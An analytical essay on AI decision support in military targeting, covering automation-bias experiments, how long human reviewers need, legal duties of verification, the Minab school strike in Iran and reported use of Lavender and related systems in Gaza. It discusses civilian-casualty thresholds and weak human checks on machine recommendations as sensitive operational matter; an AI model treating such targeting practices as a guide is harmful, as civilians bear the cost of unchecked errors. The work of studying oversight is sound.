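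Explanations can improve a reviewer's judgment or worsen it. In the Israeli study they reduced aversion and, according to the abstract reproduced on Schneier on Security, led to "more thoughtful evaluations". But a persuasive explanation of a wrong recommendation can get it approved. Kahn and colleagues, drawing on a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, warn that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. For example, "Frequent contact with known rocket crews" sounds convincing, but it would also be true of a man who sells them bread. An explanation such as "Phone registered to this man two years ago, owner not checked since" is more useful because it shows the analyst that someone needs to check who owns the phone now.

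### What nobody flagged

None of this evidence establishes how often reviewers make errors of omission. Kahn and colleagues say their design could not test for them because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice. The robot in Holbrook's study also gave an opinion in every trial.

In targeting, omissions may be harder to catch than wrong entries, because a suspicious analyst can question a wrong name that appears on a list. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes how AI can determine which options reach a commander. In its example, aircraft are short of fuel and a screen is full of structures and heat signatures, but the software highlights a single building. The commander may examine that building carefully and never consider the others.

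Who is harmed by an omission also depends on what the software misses. The army loses a target if the software misses a rocket crew, but civilians are put at risk if it misses a family in a basement, because officers may take the lack of a detection to mean that the basement is empty. A display could reduce this risk by distinguishing "searched, nobody found" from "not searched", though nobody appears to have tested whether that would change what officers do.

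### Remedies, tested and untested

The remedy with the most direct experimental support is the "cognitive forcing function", a feature of a task that makes people reason before they accept an answer. Holbrook and colleagues cite a study by Buçinca and others in which these functions reduced over-reliance on AI when people planned healthy meals. For decisions about killing, Holbrook and colleagues suggest a period of deliberation before the recommendation appears, or showing it only when the user asks for it, but they did not test either measure.

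Their own results give reason not to expect too much from the first of these, judging before seeing the advice. Their participants answered before the robot did, and still reversed their answers in most cases of disagreement. The West Point cadets also answered first. Judging first may still help, since neither study could rule that out without a comparison group that saw the advice immediately, but it does not protect a reviewer who has weak grounds for the first judgement. Writing down the first answer also lets others question a later change. If the analyst recorded "probably a shopkeeper" and changed it after seeing a score of 87, a second officer can ask what new evidence justified the change.

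Independent verification has better support. Kahn and colleagues report that, in research on automation bias, the most effective designs get people to engage critically with the output and verify it for themselves. That evidence comes mostly from outside the armed forces, but it fits the difference between people who could check the aircraft and people who could not check the symbol. For the colonel's analyst, verification would mean finding out who has the phone now rather than rereading the system's summary.

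Warning people that a machine can err has had mixed results. Holbrook's participants knew the robot was fallible and followed it anyway, whereas the Australian cadets may have taken a similar warning as a reason to ignore the labels altogether. People given only a general warning still don't know which outputs to doubt. Training is a plausible remedy, and the West Point results are consistent with it, but testing whether it works would require an experiment in which only some cadets are trained.

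Testing reviewers with deliberately planted errors is still only a proposal in targeting. Airport security services already insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to keep screeners alert and find out what they miss. An army could similarly add 50 names of known civilians to a list of 1,000. If reviewers rejected 20 of the 50, their detection rate would be 40 per cent, with a range of about 28 to 54 per cent allowing for chance. The planted cases would have to resemble real mistakes, because reviewers might catch crude errors and still miss more plausible ones. The army would also need a reliable way to stop a planted name from reaching a pilot, so it would be safer to start with exercises or old files.

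### Advice on how many deaths are acceptable

In most of these experiments, the advice was factually right or wrong. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) instead examined how an adviser affects a value judgement about whose deaths to accept. In the study, 62 American cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser in a simulated command post. They then faced an imaginary war in which they had to divide the deaths between soldiers and civilians. Of the five options, one killed six million soldiers and no civilians, another killed four million civilians and no soldiers, and the other three spread the deaths between the two groups.

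After each cadet had chosen, the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians. Thirty of the 62 cadets moved toward that choice, 20 of the 41 with a robot adviser and 10 of the 21 with a human one. The adviser then recommended minimising civilian deaths instead, and 28 of those 30 changed again. About a third of all the cadets ended up more protective of civilians than they had been at the start. Some wrote that they did not trust a computer's morals, but the robot swayed as large a share of cadets as the human did.

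This partly supports the critics' fear, because a single written recommendation changed many cadets' views about whose lives to sacrifice. It gives less support to the idea that software is especially dangerous, because a human adviser had much the same effect. The groups were small, and every cadet received the two recommendations in the same order. No group went without advice, so some cadets may have changed their views simply because the researchers asked again. Tossell and colleagues suggest presenting competing values together. For the colonel, that would mean seeing the case for refusing the strike beside the case for approving it.

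### From volunteers to a headquarters

Real targeting staff have advantages the volunteers lacked. They can open files, call a colleague and ask for another drone pass, and they know that somebody may investigate the strike. A second reviewer may also catch what the first missed, at least if the second has not read the first's conclusion.

Other differences suggest that the experiments overstate how well reviewers catch mistakes. In both the West Point and Holbrook experiments, the advice was wrong about half the time. A system that an army kept in use would presumably be right far more often, and reviewers would get used to agreeing with it. Volunteers also don't have a general waiting for an answer or friends under rocket fire. Fear might make an officer cling to the machine's answer or, as on the Vincennes, disregard it. Even the Israeli personnel, the most relevant participants, were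 deciding about strikes that would never happen, and Shereshevsky urges caution about what he calls a single study with clear limitations.

The colonel cannot take a detection rate for her headquarters from these experiments, because their results vary too widely. In one, wrong advice overturned few answers, and in another, random advice overturned most of them. If she wants to know how many of the machine's mistakes her own reviewers miss, somebody has to test those reviewers on their own system during a night shift.

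### Planning for a bias that everybody knows about

States have acknowledged the problem. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, calls for training to "mitigate the risk of automation bias". A draft from the UN talks on autonomous weapons in May 2025 calls for measures to detect, correct or mitigate it. Neither text is binding, but an officer from one of the endorsing countries could hardly claim that the bias was unforeseeable.

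Foreseeability matters because commanders must do everything feasible to verify a target. If armies know that people under pressure tend to accept a plausible recommendation, that duty should extend to organising the review so that this happens less often. A reasonable commander would plan for the bias much as she plans for tired pilots. Human approval of a name would be a poor defence if the command had good reason to expect the reviewer to approve nearly anything.

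The duty to check the machine's work depends on how burdensome a check is as well as on the evidence that it helps. Asking the analyst to write down a conclusion before seeing the score takes little time, so a commander would need a good reason not to do it, even though its benefit in targeting is unproven. Checking one fact that the system did not use may take hours, but the evidence for it is better. Staffs can reasonably differ over whether to test reviewers with planted errors, but it is harder to justify having no estimate, after months of use, of how many mistakes the reviewers catch.

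Much of this is outside the colonel's control. She cannot redesign the display before dawn, but she can ask her analyst what he thought before he saw the score and what he has checked since. The command that wrote the procedure is responsible for it. If standing procedures call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants, Kahn and colleagues would attribute the resulting errors to the organisation's senior levels rather than to an individual operator's bias.

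A commander also has to plan for reviewers' distrust of the machine's advice, mainly when that advice is a reason for caution. Refusing a strike the machine recommends breaks no rule on proportionality or precautions, but attacking without looking into its warning about civilians may well be a failure to take a feasible precaution.

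## How much time a review needs

Finding out who currently has a phone takes longer than approving a name on a screen. No article of the Protocol, including Article 57, sets a minimum time for a person to review a recommendation before approving or rejecting it. An officer watching live video of a launcher firing rockets may have verified the target in ten seconds, but would not learn that the man is a baker by spending an hour rereading the summary behind his score of 87.

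Approval time matters in law mainly as evidence of what a reviewer could have checked. If the check that would have exposed an error takes half an hour, a reviewer who had 20 seconds did not do that check. Whether the army should have given the reviewer half an hour depends on what was feasible.

### Who set the deadline

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks in Geneva that June, cites a 1996 treaty definition under which feasibility depends on "all circumstances ruling at the time". Urgency is one of those circumstances, so a court judging a hurried review would have to ask what the attacker stood to lose by taking another ten minutes or another day.

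In counterfire, the time available for a review depends on what the enemy does. Suppose howitzers start shelling one of the colonel's companies, and the gun crews may drive off within minutes. In three minutes, an officer can check the map for a hospital or school near the guns and glance at any drone footage, but she cannot find out how many people are at home in the nearest houses. Trying would expose the company to more shelling and probably let the gun crews escape, so that check is not feasible.

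Even here, the enemy causes only part of the time pressure. An army knows that it will sometimes come under fire, so it can keep its map of hospitals and schools current and decide in advance which districts are too crowded for return fire without a senior officer's consent. Coming under fire at night does not excuse using a map that nobody has updated for a year. Time pressure also stops being an excuse once the danger has passed. If the guns stopped firing an hour ago and a drone is following them down an empty road, the officer has time to look again.

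A pre-planned strike on a headquarters or a naval base allows time for review because the target will still be there next week, staff may have had a file on it for years, and the attacker chooses the night. If the reviewing officer gets only 20 seconds for it, this is usually because her own command scheduled hundreds of other strikes for the same night.

The colonel's strike on the apartment block falls between these cases. The rocket commander's habits create the deadline at dawn, but he may well sleep at home again tomorrow, so waiting might mean only one more day of rocket fire. That day would do real harm, and on some days the harm is terrible. But if his name reached headquarters at noon and waited until nine in the evening because the reviewers were busy with 300 others, the army itself used up nine of the hours she now lacks.

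### Can an army plead its own haste?

Human Rights Watch argues that a shortage of time does not excuse an army's missed precautions if the army caused the shortage by choosing an AI-enabled method that leaves less time for verification. Its briefing accepts that feasibility varies with the circumstances, but objects that a party "should not be able to manufacture the very time pressure" that it later offers as an excuse. Otherwise an army could reduce its legal duties by buying faster software, and the armies with the most resources for verification would be the most able to do so.

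This is an argument about how to read the law. Human Rights Watch cites no judgment that adopts it, and at this point the briefing cites only Dorsey and Bo's article on the targeting cycle. The reading still fits the text well, because Article 57 applies to those who plan attacks as well as those who approve them, and planners choose the tempo.

The military reply is that speed is itself an advantage. The definition of feasible expressly includes military considerations, and speed has long been one. If an army can destroy 500 missile launchers in one night, spreading the work over ten nights would give most of the crews time to disperse and fire. Some of those missiles would kill soldiers, and perhaps civilians in the cities they hit. Admiral Cooper said in March 2026 that AI tools help American leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". After an exercise in Estonia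 in 2025, the British army presented its prototype targeting system, ASGARD, as a way to cut the targeting cycle from hours or days to minutes. An enemy with comparable software can also force an army to act faster, which makes it harder to say which side caused the haste.

The reply shows that a chosen tempo is not unlawful in itself, but it does not justify the same haste for every target. A launcher that may fire tomorrow is worth hitting tonight, while a strike on a barracks can usually wait a few days. Even when an attack must come as a surprise, staff can verify the fixed targets in secret during the preceding months. On the night of the attack, they need to recheck only what may have changed.

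The advantage of speed also has to be real. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former American official now at the Carnegie Endowment, says that leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory". According to the article's sources, Cooper had told Washington by July that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, yet in late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region. The pace of the first night may still have helped, since slower strikes might have left Iran with more missiles. But an army that cites speed as a reason for skipping a check should at least be able to say what it would have lost by striking that kind of target more slowly.

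Human Rights Watch also wants a moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until states adopt safeguards. One safeguard would keep the speed and scale of operations within the "cognitive capacities of users". The moratorium goes much further than the argument about haste, which would apply equally to a staff that rushed its work without AI.

### The hours behind a thousand names

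The extra staff time a slower review takes is easy to calculate. In a hypothetical case, an army wants to get through 1,000 recommendations in a day, and each reviewer works eight hours.

| Time per recommendation | Reviewer-hours for 1,000 | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 | 1 |
| 5 minutes | 83 | 11 |
| 30 minutes | 500 | 63 |

At 20 seconds per name, one officer can review the whole list of 1,000 in under six hours. At half an hour per name, the list takes 63 people a full working day. That is a lot of people for one headquarters but not for an army, so much of the time pressure comes from decisions about staffing. In the American comparison described earlier, 20 people using Maven did targeting work that had once occupied 2,000. If those 20 did nothing but review 1,000 names a day, they would have less than ten minutes for each.

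To judge whether the longer review is feasible, the army also has to know how many wrong strikes it would prevent. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 names are wrong, and reviewers catch 10 of them if they spend 20 seconds on each name but 60 if they spend half an hour. The longer review prevents 50 more wrong strikes and takes about 494 more reviewer-hours, or roughly ten hours per strike prevented. If a wrong strike would kill five civilians, as in the baker's case, that is about two hours of staff time per life saved. It would be hard to argue that this is too much, unless the delay also let many real targets escape.

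The answer depends on these figures. If the reviewers can examine only the system's own summary, they may catch hardly more errors in half an hour than in 20 seconds, as the experiments on human reviewers suggested, and the extra hours would be wasted.

Some names also need less review than others. An army could spend five minutes on each of 800 names for which there is footage of men carrying rockets, and half an hour on each of the 200 that depend on phone records. That would take 167 reviewer-hours, a third of the 500 needed to give every name 30 minutes. But somebody has to sort the names first, and an error that makes a weak case look strong would also send it to the shorter review.

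### A last look and an only look

Twenty seconds may be enough for a final confirmation. Two analysts might already have spent three days on the rocket commander, confirming who uses the phone, matching his face to a photograph and watching him enter the block. A lawyer and a planner might have considered the weapon and the expected deaths. Shortly before the strike, the colonel then has to establish only that this is still the man and the building in the file, and that nothing has changed since the planners finished. If a drone is overhead and the street is empty, she can do that in seconds.

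If nobody has done the earlier work, the reviewer has to use the same 20 seconds to check the man's identity, his role, the building and the neighbours, consider the alternatives, and weigh lives against military advantage. Even an experienced reviewer can't do all that in 20 seconds. So we can't settle the legal question from reports of approvals lasting about 20 seconds in Gaza unless we also know what checks each name had already been through.

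Earlier verification also goes out of date, so a short final check is safe only if it covers whatever could have changed since the last full one. The officer must be able to stop the strike. If her staff treat her approval as a formality because the analysts have already agreed, and the analysts were less careful because they knew she would check their work afterwards, nobody may have properly reviewed the strike.

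An army could record who checked which fact, when, and from what source. An investigator would learn more from that record than from how many seconds passed between a name appearing and someone approving it.

### Thirteen thousand targets in a month

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and, by O'Connor's account, hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but that figure does not measure approval time, since many teams worked in parallel and staff had prepared at least some of the targets long before.

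Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior American officials said the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons for them. According to Human Rights Watch, Maven reportedly ran together with Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion article for Foreign Policy In Focus, cites Reuters as reporting that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes. "Supported" could mean that the software proposed the target, or only that an officer used it to assign an aircraft, and the difference matters a good deal for verification.

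The official position throughout was that people decided. Cooper said that humans make the final decisions, and NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours* quotes a Central Command spokesman, Timothy Hawkins, as saying that the technology "helps soldiers make smarter decisions faster". *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes analysts as responsible for validating the labels that the AI puts on images, a step that Maven makes quick.

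These statements answer the fear that machines are firing on their own, but they do not include how long an officer spent on a target or what the officer looked at. Feldstein thinks the time available to review intelligence is "exceedingly small" and expects mistakes as a result, but this is an outside expert's judgement and he gives no figure. Witnesses told a congressional hearing on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, according to Oliverio (2026) in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The witnesses are plainly right about verification, because an officer can sign an approval without having checked anything.

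### The school in Minab

The war's best-known mistake happened in its first hour, when American cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, while children were in class. The UN fact-finding mission concluded that two missiles hit the school and that 123 of the 157 dead were children. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that fifteen of the children were six years old. The local prosecutor's total was 156 dead. Iranian state media reported a higher toll of 168 children and 14 adults, which KEYT, an American television station, repeated in July. The mission's count is probably the best available, because the mission was independent and had more than six months to investigate.

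*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that the school stood less than 100 yards from the Revolutionary Guard's naval base. A wall had separated the two by 2016 at the latest, so the Defense Intelligence Agency's military label for the building was at least nine years out of date on the day of the strike, and perhaps as many as thirteen.

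Somebody had presumably verified the site as military once, and the label may have been correct then. An officer who made a final check in February 2026 and relied on that earlier work would have found that the coordinates matched the file. As at Belgrade, the file was wrong, so a match could confirm only that staff had copied it accurately.

The American inquiry has moved slowly. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been hit. Shalev writes that Cooper conceded on 19 May that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. Egypt Independent reports that a general from outside Central Command led the investigation and submitted a first version in April, but that members of Congress say the command then held on to it. An official quoted by KEYT attributed the delay to the need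 to look further into failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. Representative Jason Crow asked in October for a release date, and EconoTimes relays a Bloomberg report that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections on 3 November. On 26 November, O'Connor reported that the findings were still unpublished.

Shalev writes that the UN investigators sent three letters to Washington and got no reply. They presumably had to assess American precautions, and reach their war-crime finding, without American records of who checked what. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks they could have made a more convincing case. A record of the review would help most here, because recklessness depends on what the attackers knew and ignored.

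### Did AI cause it?

Nobody has established whether AI played a part in the mistake. EconoTimes reports that people involved in the internal review told Bloomberg that Maven had recommended the school site and that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, published in March, cites sources who blame people for the error. The Washington Post (2026) reported the same month that the cause was probably an intelligence error on the target list.

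These accounts are compatible. The wrong label was in the database before any software recommended the site, so AI did not create the original error. It may still have made the error harder to catch, if staff trusted the old database entry more because Maven had recommended the site. Investigators would have to establish whether staff would have rechecked the site without the recommendation, and whether they rechecked similar sites that Maven had not proposed. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that in his own assessment AI had helped with the targeting but a human made the final call. Even if he is right, that person may have relied too much on AI.

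The role of haste is a little clearer, though the evidence for it also comes from anonymous sources. According to The New Arab, CNN's sources said that the decision to ignore the software's alerts for "expediency" contributed directly to the strike. EconoTimes, citing Bloomberg, reports that Maven had cut work on lists of proposed targets from hours to minutes, and that specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site before the attack. Bloomberg linked their absence to staff cuts and to decisions about the team's role. If these reports are accurate, the reviewers' own side caused their shortage of time.

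The necessary check was also short. Semafor notes that public information showed a school at the site. A reviewer with only the old file would have had little reason to doubt it, but anyone who compared an old satellite image with a recent one could have seen the change. If that comparison takes ten minutes, which is a guess, 21 analysts could check 1,000 fixed sites in one working day. Software could do some of this too. The Decoder reports that the military missed a note identifying the site as a school, and describes a proposal to automatically check sites against services such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to examine.

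The strongest defence is that the planners could not know which of their thousands of files was wrong, so they would have had to recheck all the old ones, which might have delayed the attack. But the attackers chose the date and the naval base was not going to move, so they could have rechecked the old files during the preparations or left the doubtful sites for the second day. Perhaps they had a reason to hit every building around the base in the first hour, but no published account gives one.

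After the strike, staff also had a specific reason to distrust old labels. KEYT's sources said that evidence of outdated intelligence was emerging within a week. Thousands more strikes followed that month. According to the article on the missing stop rule, no American rule requires a pause and an independent audit after grave civilian harm. Pausing the whole campaign might have led to American deaths if Iranian launchers had used the pause to fire. Rechecking only fixed sites with old labels would have carried much less risk, and staff could have kept striking launchers in the meantime.

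Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the American government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from false assumptions that nobody checked, and that AI which merely copies existing military tasks can speed up such errors. He thinks it matters less whether a human or a machine decides than whether anyone checks the result afterwards. Lewis said militaries rarely ask for features that protect civilians, so they do not get them. In November, TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) reported that Maven's supplier was now putting civilian protection at the centre of its sales pitch. One obvious feature would hold back any target with a label more than a year old until somebody had looked at a new photograph, but a commander who wanted 1,000 strikes on the first day would also need the staff to look at the photographs.

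## What the reported use of AI in Gaza shows about due diligence

Journalists and the Israeli military disagree about the routine that officers followed before thousands of air strikes in Gaza, whereas the dispute over Minab concerns one building. The disagreement over Gaza is therefore about the officers' due diligence, the care a reasonable commander takes before relying on information. The war began on 7 October 2023, when Hamas-led attackers killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel and took roughly 250 hostages. Israel's bombing was heaviest in the two months that followed.

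Evidence about the software comes mostly from official statements and from soldiers who spoke anonymously. David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, warned in The National (2024) against jumping to conclusions, because the Israeli military had not given outsiders independent access to its systems.

### What intelligence officers told +972 Magazine

+972 Magazine's *'A mass assassination factory'*, published in November 2023 with the Hebrew-language site Local Call, drew on accounts from seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence. They described the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), a system that recommends places to bomb, including the homes of suspected militants. One former officer said that someone looked over each target before an attack but did not need to spend long on it. A member of the army's target division said that staff worked from a checklist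 and had no time to "delve deep" into a target. Each file for a private home listed the number of civilians an attack would probably kill. Under a directive called "Collateral Damage 5", staff could act on every file that listed five or fewer.

Some of the article's evidence was on the record. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, had told the news site Ynet that the army's AI produced 100 new targets a day during the 2021 war in Gaza, whereas staff had once produced 50 a year. The military also said it attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the new war, or about 430 a day.

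+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) followed in April, based on the accounts of six intelligence officers who had served in the war. They described Lavender as a machine-learning system that compares most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents with known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group, and gives almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of belonging to a military wing. Officers chose the threshold score above which a person became a potential target. Four sources said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people. A senior officer, identified as B., said this was a peak and that the number depended on the threshold. Staff lowered the threshold when targets ran short. When they defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the system marked police officers and civil defence workers.

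About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff reportedly checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's selections by hand. They judged 90 per cent to be affiliated with Hamas, and the army then allowed officers to act on the list without examining the intelligence behind each name. For suspected junior militants, the sources said, the only remaining check on identity was whether the target was male, since the armed wings have no women. An officer could check this by listening to the target's voice. B., who dealt with dozens of names a day, spent about 20 seconds on each and claimed to have contributed nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval".

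Tracking software, including a program called "Where's Daddy?", then alerted an officer when the man entered his family's home. According to the sources, the army preferred to bomb these men at home, usually at night, because its surveillance systems could easily link a person to a house. One source added about 1,200 names to the tracking software on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

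In the first weeks of the war, officers could reportedly kill up to 15 or 20 civilians alongside each junior militant without weighing the individual case. For a few senior commanders, the army accepted more than 100 civilian deaths. Three sources said the army used only unguided bombs on junior militants, to save more expensive bombs, so a strike usually destroyed the whole house.

The officers' accounts are not fully consistent. One officer, E., said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two. But the army reportedly approved automatic use of Lavender's list about two weeks into the war, and another source remembered everyone on the list being entered into the tracking software some weeks later, when ground troops entered Gaza. People who served in different units could honestly remember different things, but it remains unclear how many times the army bombed someone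 on the basis of a Lavender score and a check that the voice was male.

### The military's reply

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) published the fullest official reply on 18 June 2024 and last updated it on 19 October 2026 (IDF, 2024). The IDF calls it "completely false" that its systems select targets autonomously, or that it uses them to strike targets unlawfully. It also describes the chain of review, from analyst to intelligence officer to operational commander, on which Schmitt and Mimran base their defences.

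The military describes Lavender as a general-purpose database that organises existing intelligence about members of armed groups. It denies that Lavender is a list of confirmed operatives whom soldiers may attack, and says inclusion in the database can never be the sole basis for treating someone as a target. Commanders must assess the expected advantage and civilian harm for each strike separately, and may not approve strikes by category.

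An earlier lecture suggests that the military had more than a database. In 2023 an officer introduced as Colonel Yoav, who commanded an intelligence data science centre, told an audience at Tel Aviv University about a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, according to footage that +972 Magazine obtained. He did not name the system, and he stressed that people make the final decisions.

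In its statement, the military does not give an error rate, the number of people in Lavender, or the number of suggestions that analysts reject. Klonowska noted in her June 2024 Lieber Institute survey that the military had not disclosed how long a review takes either. The statement mainly sets out what officers must do, while the anonymous sources described what officers did, so both accounts could be accurate if some officers did not follow the rules.

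But the two sides largely agree on the standard. If inclusion in Lavender is never enough to justify a strike, an officer who bombed a man solely because he was listed there broke Israeli procedure, and probably also the duty to do everything feasible to verify the target.

### What other reporters added

Better-sourced evidence came in December 2024. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024) draws on New York Times interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, including more than 25 who had helped to vet, approve or strike targets. The reporters also reviewed dozens of military records and verified the orders with officers who knew their content.

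They found that at 1 pm on 7 October 2023 the high command authorized mid-ranking officers to endanger up to 20 civilians in each strike, even when the target was one of the lowest-ranking fighters. In earlier wars the limit was often zero, sometimes five, and rarely ten or more. On 5 November commanders halved the 20-civilian limit for strikes on low-ranking militants who posed no imminent threat. The military acknowledged that its rules of engagement had changed but said it had always acted lawfully.

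Their findings on Lavender lie between the two accounts. Sixteen soldiers and officials described databases, including Lavender, that listed suspected militants' phone numbers and addresses, which sounds much like the military's description. At least eight officers said that the amount of verification varied between units. Some units confirmed a man as a militant only after hearing him talk about his role in Hamas's military wing. Three officers said that in other units a listing in Lavender was enough. The military denied that this was its policy and said that superiors would have overruled an analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

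In the same week, The Washington Post published an investigation based on documents and accounts from more than a dozen people familiar with the systems. Two of them said analysts had needed two pieces of human-derived intelligence to validate a Lavender prediction until the army reduced this to one at the start of the war. A soldier said poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without any corroboration. Another person said that at certain times the only requirement was that the target was male. Vetting a recommendation took from three minutes to five hours.

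A former senior official also told the Post that reports to commanders did not show whether a finding came from a person or an algorithm. This undermines a premise of the case for treating machine output like other intelligence, because a commander cannot give an algorithm's findings less weight if she does not know which ones they are. The military replied that its tools had made the process more accurate and had "minimised collateral damage".

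Human Rights Watch's *Gaza* (2024) examined four digital tools, including ones used to estimate how many civilians are in an area and to tell soldiers when to attack. It concluded that the tools may be increasing the risk to civilians. The accompanying questions and answers (Human Rights Watch, 2024) found that the tools used faulty data and inexact approximations.

These sources are not all independent. Fortune (2024) noted that +972 Magazine had shared its Lavender accounts with the Guardian, so the Guardian's coverage does not independently confirm them. The Times and the Post did their own interviews, although a soldier may have spoken to more than one outlet. In the table below, "several outlets" means that reporters at two or more outlets gathered supporting accounts, most of which are anonymous.

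| Reported fact | Standing | Main support | Military's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Gospel suggests buildings and other objects to analysts | Officially confirmed | IDF | In operational use since 2021 |
| Lavender combines intelligence about people | Officially confirmed | IDF | A database, not a target list |
| Lavender gives people scores | Several outlets | +972 Magazine, The Washington Post | Statement mentions no scores |
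| Lavender marked up to 37,000 people, and 90 per cent of a sample were correct | Anonymous sources, one outlet | +972 Magazine | Denies that a kill list exists |
| Where's Daddy? sent alerts when targets were at home | Anonymous sources, one outlet for the name | +972 Magazine | Statement does not mention it |
| Some officers checked only that the target was male | Several outlets | +972 Magazine, The Washington Post | An analyst must always examine the target |
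| A check took about 20 seconds | One anonymous officer | +972 Magazine | No figure published |
| Officers could endanger up to 20 civilians to kill a junior militant | Several outlets, partly from records | Kingsley, +972 Magazine | Accepts that its rules changed |
| Staff rarely counted the civilians killed | Several outlets | Kingsley, +972 Magazine | A panel is investigating hundreds of strikes |

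### A neighbourhood's average applied to one house

The casualty estimates reportedly came from separate software. Seventeen soldiers and officials told Kingsley and colleagues that officers routinely used a simple model. The military divided Gaza into 620 sectors, most of them the size of a few city blocks, and compared phone and Wi-Fi use in each with pre-war levels to estimate how many residents remained. Officers then assumed that the residents of any given building had left at the same rate as the rest of the sector. If half the sector's residents had left, officers assumed that a house with ten pre-war residents now held five.

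Sources for +972 Magazine described the same calculation and said it sometimes produced fractions of a person. They also said that, to save time, nobody watched the house to see who was there. The Post described a better method, in which software combined phone signals with image recognition on drone footage. Different units may have used different methods.

On 16 November 2023, Israel struck a street on the edge of Gaza City, where the military said it was targeting a Hamas tunnel. The attack hit the Malaka family's house. Sixteen relatives had lived there before the war, but two surviving brothers told the Times that 52 people were inside and at least 42 died. Most of the neighbourhood had fled. If 80 per cent of its people had gone, to take an illustrative figure, the model would have estimated that about three people were in the house. Phone reception had failed across Gaza some hours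 earlier, so tracing the residents' phones might have found nobody either.

People who stay behind in a war often gather in a few buildings, so a model can estimate a neighbourhood's population correctly and still be wrong about every house in it. In a hypothetical neighbourhood of 100 houses with ten residents each, 800 people leave and the other 200 gather in ten of the houses, 20 in each. The model correctly calculates that a fifth of the residents remain, but it estimates two people in every house, including the 90 that are empty.

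Combining this model with tracking software makes the error worse. The software sends an alert only when the target is at home. If he is among the 200 who stayed, every alert points to one of the ten crowded houses, where the estimate is too low by a factor of ten. Officers could have seen part of this problem without new surveillance, because the alert was evidence that the house was not empty.

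The estimates were also often hours old by the time of the strike, according to eight officers who spoke to the Times. In mid-November 2023, the air force tried to kill a money changer connected to Islamic Jihad seven hours after anyone had last checked where he was and who was with him. He had already left, and the strike killed two women.

One of +972 Magazine's sources claimed in November 2023 that the army knew "exactly how much collateral damage there is in every home", but a source in the April article said that the model was "not connected to reality". Under the law, an officer who correctly expected 20 deaths has to justify accepting them to kill one junior militant, while an officer who expected two and killed 20 has to justify relying on the estimate.

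### The same tests on both versions

The military says an analyst independently verifies each recommendation, while critics say Lavender's score takes the place of verification. Practice apparently varied between units, so each account may be true of some of them.

The critics' version has better evidence that somebody measured the error rate, because it includes a sample and a figure. But the figure supports much less than the army reportedly inferred from it. If the sample had 300 names, the true accuracy could be anywhere between about 86 and 93 per cent through chance alone. More seriously, the checkers reportedly asked whether a person was affiliated with Hamas, which also governed Gaza and employed many civilians. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included staff of the Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. If the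 checkers used the same loose definition, they counted some civilians as correct identifications.

The sample also measured the list's error rate at only one threshold. As in the earlier base-rate example, the names that an army adds by lowering the threshold are more likely to be civilians than those already on the list. The ten per cent figure may therefore have been too low for the days when targets ran short and the army lowered the threshold. The figure also didn't include the chance that the tracking software had found the wrong house.

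The military says that its tools reduce errors, but it publishes no comparison with analysts working alone, and outsiders do not know whether anyone measured this. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the British defence institute RUSI, found no indication of a process for correcting the model while it was in use.

Checking a target's sex could catch few of Lavender's errors. B. said that most of them occurred when a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man, as in the hypothetical baker's case. Suppose 100 of 1,000 names are wrong and ten of those are women. The check removes the ten women and leaves 90 civilians among 990 names, so the share of wrong recommendations falls only from 10 to about 9 per cent.

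Some officers listened to intercepted calls only for a male voice, while others used the same kind of calls to listen for a man talking about his role in Hamas's military wing. The second check was better because it could distinguish a fighter from his brother, though it would have taken longer and might have missed careful militants. Its use by some units is good evidence that it was feasible for others, unless the units that used it had far fewer names to check or much more time.

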